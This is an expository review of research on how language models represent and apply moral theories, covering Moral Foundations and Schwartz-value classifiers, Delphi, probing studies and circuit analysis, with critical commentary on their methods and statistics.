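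Park's thesis includes a test that comes slightly closer to this. It uses MoralStrength, a similar dictionary in which crowdworkers rated how strongly each word expresses a virtue or a vice, on a scale from 1 to 9. If the embedding space captured degrees of moral meaning, words with similar ratings should be closer together. The correlations went in the expected direction but were very weak, between −0.05 and −0.13, and none was statistically significant. Park attributes this to the encoder never having learned about strength. The labels in the corpus record that a tweet is about harm but not how much harm, so a tweet about a mild insult and one about a massacre can be treated as a positive pair, just as two tweets about massacres would be.

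### From tweets to pictures

*MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) extended the approach to images. It started from CLIP, a pair of encoders that puts pictures and sentences in one embedding space, with each picture close to its caption. CLIP matches pictures by their visible features, so when given a black-and-white photograph of a handshake, it returned other black-and-white photographs. After training on moral labels, the model returned different pictures for the same photograph: a dog with its companion, people working together, two people talking and a serviceman deep in thought.

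They didn't use triples. They kept CLIP's contrastive loss and added a second one, which compares the similarity of a picture and a sentence with a target based on their labels. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of labels, the target is

$$2\,\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}-1$$

A picture and a sentence with the same labels have a target of 1, and a pair with no labels in common has −1. If the picture has harm and betrayal and the sentence only harm, they share one label out of two, and the target is 0. This suits texts and images with several labels better than triples do, because partial overlap gets a value of its own. A weight, $\lambda$, divides the training between the two losses:

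$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{moral}}$$

The best model had a weight of 0.4, so the larger part of its training still rewarded matching pictures with their captions.

Condez and colleagues trained CLIP on the same pictures and captions with and without the moral loss, which is a fairer test of labels than the one with tweets. They then used each test picture as a search query and measured how near the top of the results the model ranked pictures that shared at least one label with it. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, the original CLIP scored 0.42. Training without the moral loss left the score at 0.42, and training with it raised the score to 0.72. For captions, the original scored 0.39, compared with 0.41 after training without the moral loss and 0.62 after training with it.

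An intermediate model had no moral loss but used the labels indirectly. For three quarters of the data, Condez and colleagues swapped pictures and captions between examples with matching labels, so that a picture of someone sharing food might have a caption about someone helping an elderly neighbour. CLIP's ordinary loss then pulled the two together, and the score for pictures rose to as much as 0.54. They count this as implicit learning, but they used the labels to choose the swaps. They cite Park and colleagues as having reached the same conclusion about the need for labels. The two studies do agree, but in both the labels define the training and the test, so the model with access to them has an obvious advantage.

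The image labels deserve more doubt than the tweet labels. The labelling began with a database of 2,941 images that 2,716 people had rated. Condez and colleagues dropped the ambiguous images and trained a classifier on the remaining 2,401. The classifier then labelled 10,602 images from a general collection, and 1,997 neutral images brought the total to 15,000. More than four fifths of the training labels are therefore a model's predictions. When people checked a sample of 200 images, the classifier's chance-corrected agreement with the majority judgement was 0.45 for care but only 0.02 for authority. The test images, however, came from those that people had rated.

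Even those ratings can't represent some moral conflicts. Raters said how relevant each foundation was to an image, and how moral or immoral the image seemed overall. The model learns five foundations, and Condez and colleagues used the overall rating to choose between virtue and vice for every one that was relevant. A picture of soldiers protecting their comrades by shooting at civilians shows both loyalty and harm. Under this scheme it is labelled either loyalty and care or betrayal and harm, or is dropped from the data if its overall rating falls in the middle.

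## How tightly a theory can bind a model

MoralCLIP's labelling scheme is stricter than the theory it came from, which allows a picture to show both loyalty and harm. Researchers can also impose a theory much more loosely, by describing it in a prompt, or more strictly, by making a model's output obey rules drawn from it. The table lists the methods from loosest to strictest, using the sentence "Our country should admit more refugees this year" as an example.

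| Method | Effect on a model that reads the refugee sentence |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The model sees a description of the theory but may make little use of it |
| Labels | Training rewards the model for choosing the theory's categories, such as fairness and loyalty |
| Soft guide | Compatible categories become slightly easier to choose together, and conflicting ones slightly harder |
| Hierarchy | The model can choose a narrow category only if it has already found the broader group containing it |
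| Rules | An explicit rule counts against the model's verdict or replaces it |

### Naming a theory in the prompt

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, asked 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters to choose between two judgements of each moral scenario, such as supporting or opposing an action. With one prompt they asked only for the answer, and with another they asked for reasoning first. In a theory-based prompt, they told the model to reason with Schwartz's values and care ethics, a philosophical theory that centres on empathy and duties within relationships. In a "first principles" prompt, they named no theory and told the model to work from basic premises and definitions.

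They chose Schwartz's values and care ethics after testing all 32 pairings of four value systems (including Moral Foundations Theory) and eight ethical theories on two of the models. Schwartz with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, 62.73%, but Moral Foundations Theory with deontology reached 62.33%. The standard deviations were 6.18 and 7.39 points, so the difference is hardly evidence that one combination is better than the other.

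Compared with asking only for an answer, asking for reasoning raised accuracy by 3.6 points, the theory-based prompt by 3.7 and first principles by 7.3. The theory therefore added almost nothing to what the models gained from reasoning at all. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 models on each dataset, calculated from the individual scores that Chakraborty and colleagues published. (These averages imply slightly different gains of 3.4, 3.7 and 7.1 points.)

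| Dataset | Answer only | Reasoning | Schwartz and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope (how a value bears on a situation) | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral (real-life dilemmas) | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralCoT (breaking everyday rules, such as cutting in line) | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS (duties and excuses) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

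The theory-based prompt helped a little on three datasets but hurt on ETHICS, where eight of the 12 models did worse than with plain reasoning. Mistral-Nemo fell from 71.1% to 64.1%, although the largest Llama model rose from 68.8% to 75.9%. The losses may come from a poor fit, since the ETHICS items ask whether someone has a duty or a good excuse, while care ethics directs attention to relationships and feelings. Moral Foundations Theory with deontology might have suited them better, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't try that combination on the other ten models. They also never tested a value system without an ethical theory, so it's unclear whether Schwartz's values or care ethics caused the losses.

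In one scenario, a model answered correctly with both simple prompts and wrongly with both structured ones. The researchers think the model applied abstract principles too rigidly and neglected the practical and personal details.

The wording of a prompt can also matter for reasons unrelated to its moral content. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models assign blame differently depending on whether they give the verdict before or after the explanation, even with no new moral evidence, and that these changes are concentrated in borderline cases. A gain of a few points from a prompt that names a theory may therefore come from the steps the prompt lays out rather than from the theory, as the success of the first-principles prompt also suggests.

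### Using the theory's structure as a soft guide

Labels bind a model more tightly than a prompt because training on them changes the model itself. But a standard classifier treats the labels as unrelated. If the right answer is benevolence, the penalty is the same for choosing universalism, a neighbour on Schwartz's circle of values, as for choosing power, which lies opposite. Park and colleagues used a little more of their theory's structure by pairing each virtue with its vice for contrastive training. Schwartz's theory has more structure to use, since it predicts how every value relates to every other.

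Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested whether these predictions help a classifier recognise the 19 values of Schwartz's refined theory. They spaced the values evenly around a circle and defined the distance between values $i$ and $j$ as

$$d(i,j) = \frac{2}{19}\min\big(|i-j|,\ 19-|i-j|\big)$$

Neighbouring values are about 0.11 apart, and the most distant pairs are about 0.95 apart. One use of these distances was to penalise the classifier more during training for giving probability to values far from the correct one. This brought only limited gains, and putting the values in a random order worked just as well, so the gains didn't come from Schwartz's theory.

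Their other method leaves the trained classifier alone and changes how its probabilities become labels. Normally, the classifier assigns every value whose probability exceeds a threshold. Yeste and Rosso instead score whole sets of values and choose the set $Y$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(Y) = \sum_{k\in Y} u_k + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq Y} W_{ij} - \gamma\,(|Y|-1)$$

Here $u_k$ measures how far the probability of value $k$ is above its threshold, in log-odds. $W_{ij}$ is positive for values within two steps of each other on the circle and −0.2 for values at least eight steps apart. The last term, with $\gamma = 0.02$, discourages long lists of values. An empty set scores 0.

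An invented example is the sentence "She used her power over the council to get the refugee families fed." If the classifier gives benevolence a probability of 0.60 and power 0.32, and both have a threshold of 0.30, ordinary thresholding would assign both. In log-odds, benevolence is 1.25 above its threshold and power only 0.09. Adding power to the set would raise the score by 0.09 but incur a penalty of 0.22, because the two values are opposites and the set gets longer, so the method drops power. If power had a probability of 0.40, it would be 0.44 above its threshold and would stay. In effect, the circle raises the threshold for power from 0.30 to about 0.35 in this sentence. It can change close decisions but can't override strong evidence for a value, which matters because people do write sentences that express conflicting values.

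This method made the predicted sets more consistent with Schwartz's circle without lowering F1. Neither result is surprising, because Yeste and Rosso only considered settings that kept F1 close to its best value on the validation data (the sentences they set aside for choosing settings), and chose from those the one that agreed best with the circle. Random orderings and orderings based on which values occur together in the data didn't bring the same improvement, but the measure of consistency was based on the true circle, which gave the true ordering an advantage. The method can also make a difference in few cases, since only about 12% of the test sentences that express any value express more than one.

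Describing the circle in a prompt to Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger model, changed its answers, but the results did not match those of the trained classifier.

### Forcing predictions through a hierarchy

Schwartz's theory also sorts the 19 values into broader groups. Openness to change, for example, contains stimulation and two kinds of self-direction. Finding a broad group should be easier than finding a narrow value, so a researcher might have a model look for the group first and then consider only the values inside it.

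Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested this in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* They used 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, with 44,758 for training, 14,904 for validation and 14,569 for testing. About half of the sentences express at least one value. All of them are in English, but only about 14% were written in it, according to *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a companion study of the same data. The rest are machine translations from eight languages, and translation may have blurred some of the wording that signals a value.

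The main model was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Eight overlapping groups form four opposed pairs, and the table shows how well models identified them. The scores are macro F1, averaged over the two groups in each pair. For comparison, the second column shows the score a model would get by assigning both groups to every test sentence, which is determined by how common the groups are.

| Pair of groups | Both groups for every sentence | Plain model, threshold 0.5 | Plain model, tuned thresholds | Best model |
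|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and self-protection | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Social focus and personal focus | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Openness to change and conservation | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Self-transcendence and self-enhancement | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Yeste and Rosso conclude that models can learn the groups, most easily growth and self-protection. But much of that pair's high score comes from how common both groups are. Compared with assigning both groups in a pair to everything, the models gain more on self-transcendence and self-enhancement.

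The model uses a gate to ensure that its predictions always follow the hierarchy. If its score for a group is below a threshold, the gate sets every value in that group to zero, however confident the model is about the individual values. The drawback is that a value can't be restored once the gate has removed it.

Suppose 100 sentences express a certain value. The group stage finds the right group for 70 of them, and the value stage alone would find the value in 60. If the errors of the two stages are independent, the value stage finds 60% of the 70 sentences that get through, or 42. The total could be as high as 60 if both stages miss the same difficult sentences, or as low as 30 if they miss different ones. The group stage can never raise the total above what the value stage would find alone. Adding an earlier stage that checks whether a sentence expresses any value at all, and catches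 80% of those that do, would reduce the 42 to about 34 if its errors were also independent.

A gate can still help by removing false alarms. If the value stage has a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.60, its F1 is 0.55. A gate that cuts recall to 0.42 must raise precision to 0.78 to keep the same F1.

In practice, the gates did not remove enough false alarms. The table shows macro F1 over the values in each group for the best gated system and for a model that predicts the values directly.

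| Group | Direct prediction | Through the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Self-protection | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| Social focus | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Personal focus | 0.305 | 0.287 |
| Openness to change | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Conservation | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.338 | 0.320 |

Direct prediction was better than the gate for seven of the eight groups, and the difference was statistically significant for four of them. The differences are small, and Yeste and Rosso trained each model only once, so they treat gaps of less than one or two points with caution, including the one in the gate's favor.

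A gate's benefit can be overstated if the score covers only the sentences that pass it. Adding a gate that checked for the presence of any value before the group stage raised the score for growth and self-protection on the validation data from 0.58 to 0.77. But the higher score excluded the sentences the gate had removed, many of which contained no values. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate.

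### A cheaper fix than structure

Adjusting thresholds often helped more than using the hierarchy. A classifier usually assigns a label when its probability exceeds 0.5, but humility appears in only 0.24% of the training sentences, so a model will seldom give it a probability that high. Lowering the threshold finds more cases but also produces more false alarms. Yeste and Rosso used the validation data to choose each threshold, picking the one that caught the most cases while keeping at least 40% of the positive answers correct.

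They credit this tuning with raising the score for social and personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57, but the table of groups shows that tuning took the plain model only to 0.43. The models that reached 0.57 also had extra information, such as names of people and organisations or lists of words associated with anxiety. For openness and conservation, tuning lowered the plain model's score from 0.42 to 0.38, probably because openness is so rare that the best threshold on the validation data doesn't carry over to the test data.

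The companion study has cleaner evidence because Yeste and Rosso changed only the threshold, using a single one for all 19 values. Macro F1 rose from 0.282 to 0.315. Extra features such as word lists added at most 0.005 on average, which they couldn't distinguish from random variation between training runs. The untuned model had already matched the best English entry, a multi-stage system, in the 2024 competition for which the dataset was prepared. Without such a simple baseline, a researcher could easily credit a theory's structure with a gain that came from better thresholds.

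### Adding rules to a learned judge

Delphi began without a moral theory of this kind. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, the 1.7 million everyday judgements that Alizadeh and colleagues later drew on for their tests. They started with UNICORN, a version of a Google language model with 11 billion parameters that had already learned to answer questions about everyday life. Delphi learned to classify each situation as good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and to judge it in a short phrase such as "it's rude". It also learned to agree or disagree with moral statements. Many were paired with a version that reversed the judgement, so that Delphi could learn to reject the wrong one.

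In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of new examples, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples in its prompt. Delphi had an advantage because the new examples came from the same collection as its training data. Its judgements were often sensitive to context. For example, it called killing a bear wrong, accepted it when the purpose was to save a child, and rejected it again when the purpose was to please a child.

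Jiang and colleagues chose to train Delphi on examples instead of giving it rules. Rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and researchers have more influence over the result if they choose the rules. But Delphi repeated its annotators' biases and made mistakes that people rarely make, especially when a query gave an atrocity a good purpose. The researchers then tried two ways of correcting it.

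A looser way to guide Delphi was to add selected training data. The researchers took 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about race or gender, and had at least three people check or correct each answer. Delphi's answers had wrongly denied people a human right in 1.3% of the 8,094 test claims about different groups, and the extra training reduced this to 0.7%. The researchers decided which subjects needed attention, but crowdworkers still made the judgements.

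The other way, Delphi-Hybrid, adds explicit rules based on Gert's common morality, a philosophical theory rather than a psychological one. The system rewords the query and splits it into parts, and Delphi produces a judgement for each version and each part. Another language model, COMET, predicts the event's implications, such as someone's intentions or what might happen next. The system counts the words in these predictions that relate to Gert's principles, such as not killing or causing pain, and applies its rules to the counts to produce further judgements. Under one rule, killing is probably acceptable if the event implies saving life more strongly than taking it.

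These judgements often conflict, so the system looks for the set with the highest score. A set's score is the sum of the weights of its judgements, plus one point for each conflict it avoids by leaving out at least one of the conflicting judgements. Delphi's judgements of the full query and its rewordings have a weight of 3, while its judgements of the parts and the judgements from rules have a weight of 1.

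One of the paper's example queries is "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi on its own judges neutral. In a simplified version, Delphi judges two rewordings and the fragment "mass genocide" negatively, and the rule against killing also gives a negative judgement. If all four conflict with the neutral judgement, keeping everything scores 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 11. Dropping the neutral judgement loses 3 points but gains 4 by removing the four conflicts, for a total of 12. The system therefore drops it, and the remaining judgements produce a negative verdict. Without the rule, the two options would tie at 10.

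The rules therefore have only a small influence on a process that Delphi's own judgements dominate. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on difficult queries that people had submitted to the website, but 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from Gert's rules, because rewording and splitting the query would probably have corrected some mistakes without the rules.

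A stricter system could treat the rule against killing as a veto. It would never approve of genocide, but it would also condemn killing a bear to save a child. The veto would also depend heavily on COMET's guesses, since a rule can apply only if those guesses contain the right words. A hierarchy has the same weakness, because a mistake at an early stage can't be corrected later.

### When structure helps

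The best argument for structure is that it can make up for a shortage of labels. In the value data, humility appears in only about 107 training sentences, while growth, one of the groups it belongs to, appears in more than 11,000. A model could use what it learns about growth to make better guesses about humility. Yeste and Rosso suggest using group probabilities to adjust the predictions for individual values without ruling any out, but they did not test this in their study of the groups. They also did not check whether the hierarchy becomes more useful as labels become scarcer, so the argument is plausible but unproven.

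This help may matter less for larger models. Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with fewer than 2,000 training examples, 0.1% of the full set, presumably because its base model had already learned a good deal about everyday life. Structure is more likely to help when it supplies something the model lacks, as Chen and colleagues' definitions seemed to do for the theory of morality as cooperation.

Even then, the categories have to be sound enough to guide a prediction. In the scheme that Yeste and Rosso used, humility and achievement each belong to both growth and self-protection, which are supposed to be opposites. A sentence about humility counts towards both groups, so knowing that a sentence expresses growth does little to predict whether it also expresses self-protection. This overlap is less of a problem for a soft guide than for a rule that forbids opposites from appearing together.

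A hard gate also requires an accurate group stage. In the example with a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.60, suppose the gate raises precision to 0.60. The system would then need a recall of 0.50 to keep the same F1, so the group stage would have to let through 83% of the sentences that the value stage gets right. The best average F1 for any pair is 0.58. A group detector with that F1 and a recall of 83% would have a precision of about 0.44. More than half of the sentences it let through would not belong to the group, so it would do little of the filtering it was added to do.

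## Whether the theory's categories emerge without being taught

Developers have less reason to build a theory's categories into a model if the model has already learned them from ordinary text. Park and colleagues concluded that a model needs human labels to learn them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues studied 14 larger models and argue nearly the opposite, that a pluralistic moral structure can emerge from the statistical patterns of language without anyone teaching it.

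Size may explain part of the disagreement, but the two studies also ran different tests. Park and colleagues checked whether texts with the same label lie close together. Yu and colleagues used labelled examples to find a direction for each foundation, then checked whether other texts labelled with that foundation lie further along it. They can do so even if they don't lie close together.

### Three meanings of "emerge"

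Suppose a model gives each sentence two numbers. The first is 10 for sentences about immigration and −10 for sentences about football. The second is 1 for an appeal to fairness and −1 for an appeal to loyalty. Four sentences, one for each combination of topic and appeal, then lie at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). An algorithm that sorts them into two clusters will group them by topic, because sentences on the same topic are 2 apart and the two topics are 20 apart.

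Someone with labels can find the distinction between fairness and loyalty that clustering misses, because the vectors already contain it. The fairness sentences average (0, 1) and the loyalty sentences average (0, −1). Subtracting the loyalty average from the fairness average gives (0, 2), which points along the second coordinate. A new sentence's position in that direction shows which value it appeals to.

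Even then, the model may not use it. If the model's verdicts on whether an action is acceptable depend on some third number, changing the second won't change those verdicts. "The categories emerge" can therefore mean three things, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The categories form clusters unprompted | Group the model's vectors without labels and compare the groups with the foundations |
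| The categories are readable | Find a direction or train a probe with labelled examples, then try it on new text |
| The model judges with the categories | Change or remove the information and see whether the verdicts change |

### A direction for each foundation

Yu and colleagues mainly tested whether the categories are readable. They began with the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence scenarios written by psychologists that each describe a violation of one foundation. In one scenario about care, a girl laughs at a pupil who forgets her lines in the school play. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote more scenarios in the same style. After expert review, there were a little over 200 for each foundation. Another 216 scenarios described breaches of convention, following Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules.

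The direction for a foundation is a difference of means, as in the toy example:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\mathbf{h}_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j\in B}\mathbf{h}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the model's internal vector at the end of a scenario, $A$ is the set of scenarios for one foundation and $B$ is the set about convention. Yu and colleagues calculated $\mathbf{v}$ separately for every layer and scaled it to length 1. Then they gave the model comments from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, without the labels, and took the dot product of each comment's vector with $\mathbf{v}$. If the direction captures care, comments that annotators labelled as care should score higher than non-moral ones. They used only comments with a single label that the annotators were confident about.

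Yu and colleagues measured how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match those in another, and divided this by the typical spread within a group, so a distance of 0.39 means a shift of 0.39 standard deviations. They report a significant separation in all 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority was the clearest foundation, with a median distance of 0.39, and loyalty was the least clear, with a median of 0.24.

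These differences are small. The AUC was above 0.55 in every combination, but its median for loyalty was only 0.56. Given one loyalty comment and one non-moral comment, the direction would rank the loyalty comment higher 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the best cut-off would sort about 55% of comments correctly at a distance of 0.24. Even at the largest of the 35 distances, for purity in Qwen2.5 7B, it would sort only about 64% correctly. Chen and colleagues got an AUC of 0.80 on text from the same corpus just by prompting GPT-4o-mini, though they did not restrict the text to the same comments.

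The choice of layer makes the count of 35 out of 35 less impressive. For each combination, Yu and colleagues dropped the layers where the labelled comments scored lower than the baseline, then reported the layer with the largest separation on these same comments. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the labelled comments scored lower in about a third of the layers. Picking the best of several dozen layers will often produce some separation even if the signal is weak.

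However, the test was hard. Reddit comments look nothing like tidy scenarios that begin "You see a man …", and a difference of means is a crude way to extract a direction. A probe trained on the comments themselves would probably do better. The low figures show that these particular directions transfer poorly, but the models may well contain more information about the foundations than the directions capture.

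The evidence that this structure comes from ordinary pretraining is stronger, because base models have had no other training. Yu and colleagues compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version and found changes in both directions. The distance for care rose by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B, while all five distances fell by 0.09 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5 7B. Little changed in Llama 3.1 70B, except that the share of layers with the order reversed fell from 25% to 3%. Later training seems to reshape structure that the base model already has. The comparison slightly favours the base models, since it uses the layer where the base model did best.

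### Which foundations the models keep apart

Yu and colleagues also built directions between pairs of foundations, such as care and authority, to test whether a model distinguishes the foundations from one another. Comparing each foundation with non-moral text can't show this, because a single signal for moral language, present in all five directions, could also have produced 35 successes.

Loyalty and authority were hardly separate in any of the 14 models, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B the distance was 0.07, so telling a loyalty comment from an authority comment is practically guesswork. Purity was far from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.82 from authority. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory usually groups fairness with care as an individualizing foundation.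 The models therefore seem to have roughly three categories: care, purity, and a mixture of fairness, loyalty and authority.

Yu and colleagues suggest that models mix loyalty with authority because pretraining and later training both reward compliance. Later training can't be the whole explanation, because the two were already close in the base models. Betrayal and subversion were also unusually close in the off-the-shelf encoder that Park and colleagues used, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

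The tone of the scenarios may also have contributed. On an automatic measure, the authority scenarios scored as more negative than the scenarios about convention, and the loyalty scenarios scored as more positive. The direction that appears to represent authority may therefore partly represent complaints.

### Six directions with something in common

Reblitz-Richardson, in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used cleaner material and got much higher accuracy. The study covers six foundations, including liberty, with 40 sentence pairs for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation on 32 pairs and tested it on the other eight. The study used three base models from Ai2, a research institute that publishes its training checkpoints.

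Nearly all the probes were at least 90% accurate in the smallest model, and each foundation's probe reached 100% at some layer. With only 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 79%. The probes already did this well at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine words, so they can probably get much of the answer from individual words.

The main result is that the six probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 at a middle layer, an angle of about 75 degrees. The similarities would be close to 1 if the model only had one general detector for moral language, because all six directions would be nearly the same, and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing to do with each other.

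One way to picture this is to write each direction as a shared part plus a part of its own:

$$\mathbf{w}_i = a\,\mathbf{m} + \sqrt{1-a^2}\;\mathbf{r}_i$$

Suppose $\mathbf{m}$ and all the $\mathbf{r}_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity of any two directions is then $a^2$. The average is 0.26, so about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six foundations, and the rest is specific to its own foundation.

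For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way for six non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic). Their directions had an average similarity of only 0.013, so the moral directions share something that doesn't come from the method. But what they share may not be morality. Concepts like tense and topic have no reason to be related, whereas six related concepts, such as six kinds of illness or sport, would presumably share a direction too. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson did not run the control that would separate emotion from morality.

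The checkpoints show when this structure appears during training. The table gives averages for the six probes in the smallest model.

| Training step | Cosine similarity | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

Before the model was trained, the probes did no better than chance, so their later success can't come from the probes alone. In learning to predict text, the model learned something that lets a probe recognise each foundation after seeing 32 pairs.

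A direction may reflect the sentences used to find it as well as the moral foundation. Reblitz-Richardson derived directions for the largest model from 30 of the psychologists' original vignettes, five per foundation, and compared them with directions from the main dataset. The similarity between the two datasets' directions was 0.19 for care and only 0.07 for authority. Calculated the same way, the average similarity between directions for different foundations within the main dataset was about 0.41. Five vignettes give a noisy direction, which would lower the agreement between datasets. Even so, a care direction found with one set of sentences may not be the care direction for other text.

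Dilemmas further test whether the directions capture anything beyond the sentences used to find them. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the protocol would mean hours more pain, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations and measured how much of it lies in the plane spanned by the two foundations' own directions. On average, that plane contained 11.8% of the direction's squared length, compared with 4.4% for planes of unrelated foundations. The model therefore seems to represent a dilemma like the nurse's partly in terms of care and authority. The other 88% may reflect the conflict itself, or just the story-like form of the dilemmas.

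### A test that could not succeed

Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that the directions for the individualizing foundations, here care, fairness and liberty, will be closer to each other than to those for the binding foundations, which are loyalty, authority and purity. Reblitz-Richardson gives all the similarities between the six directions for one middle layer. They average 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them, so the grouping makes practically no difference there.

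To judge whether such a gap could be due to chance, Reblitz-Richardson compared the theory's grouping with every other way to divide six foundations into two groups of three. There are ten such splits, because each of the 20 ways to choose three foundations gives the same split as choosing the other three. Even if the theory's split had the largest gap, a split picked at random would match it one time in ten, so the p-value would be 0.10. Significance usually requires a p-value below 0.05, so no data could have confirmed the prediction on this test.

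A non-significant result from this test is therefore uninformative by itself. The ranking is a little more useful, because in the smallest model the theory's split never came higher than fourth out of ten at any layer, so that model's results don't favour it even slightly. Yu and colleagues didn't find the two groups either. They point out that the groups are also unstable in people, since surveys in different countries find different relationships among the foundations.

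As in Yu and colleagues' study, loyalty and authority were the most similar pair at the middle layer in Reblitz-Richardson's data, and fairness was closer to authority than to care. The studies disagree about purity, which stood apart in most of Yu and colleagues' models but fell into the same cluster as care at 10 of 16 layers in Reblitz-Richardson's smallest model.

### No clusters in the larger model either

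Reblitz-Richardson also ran the kind of test that Park and colleagues had used, on a model with 7.3 billion parameters. This test used clustering algorithms instead of probes to group the vectors of the moral sentences without labels. Reblitz-Richardson then compared the groups with the foundations using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. The highest value at any layer was 0.032.

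In the same model, probes could recognise each foundation almost perfectly, yet the foundations had almost no influence on which sentences were close together. This resolves most of the apparent conflict. Park and colleagues were right that the clusters don't form by themselves, at least in the models anyone has tested this way, and Yu and colleagues were right that pretraining leaves readable information about the foundations. However, "structure emerges from language alone" somewhat overstates the result, because finding the directions requires labelled scenarios.

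In practice, the amount of labelling needed depends on the task. Searching a collection for texts that make similar moral appeals requires distances between texts that reflect the foundations, and Park and colleagues needed thousands of labelled tweets to produce them. Flagging texts that involve loyalty may take only a probe and a few dozen good examples. Distinguishing loyalty from authority would probably take more examples, because the probes only had to separate each foundation from neutral text.

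### What the model uses when it judges

A model may not use all the information that can be read from its internal vectors. Yu and colleagues report that pushing these vectors along a foundation's direction changes the model's answers to a moral questionnaire, which suggests that the direction has some influence. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked the more basic question of whether models have any mechanism specifically for moral judgement.

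The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, so that one version is better than the other. Five annotators, who didn't know what each pair was for, decided which standard each pair involved, and 227 pairs passed this check.

| Kind of pair | Number | Example (better/worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | Comforting/mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | Inspecting/forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
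| Etiquette | 22 | Greeting/avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | Trimming/hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | Verifying/trusting a surprising statistic before citing it |
| Descriptive | 40 | A good or bad thing or situation, with nobody's conduct at issue |

Liga and colleagues followed each phrase with "is morally" or just "is", and measured the model's verdict as the probability of 14 approving words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 disapproving ones. They then tested attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They ran the model on the worse version of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and recorded how much the verdict changed.

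Raw effects are misleading here, because almost every head had larger effects on the moral pairs than on the original set of neutral ones. Liga and colleagues therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{h'}|}$$

In an invented model with three heads, the effects might be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a moral pair and 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 on an etiquette pair. Each head looks five times as important for morality, but the heads' shares of the total effect are 60%, 30% and 10% on both pairs, so no head specialises in morality.

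The 14 real models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, behaved much like this one. For each model, Liga and colleagues took the ten heads that had looked most moral on an earlier set of pairs. On the new pairs, their share for moral judgements divided by their share for the other four standards was 1.00 when the prompt included "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Disabling the ten heads removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better version of moral pairs, and 28% for pairs under the other standards. The heads were also active when nobody's conduct was at issue, as when someone wins or loses a raffle. They seem to help judge whether things are good or bad in general. (When the models had to choose between two options marked A and B, the heads mattered clearly in only about half of them.)

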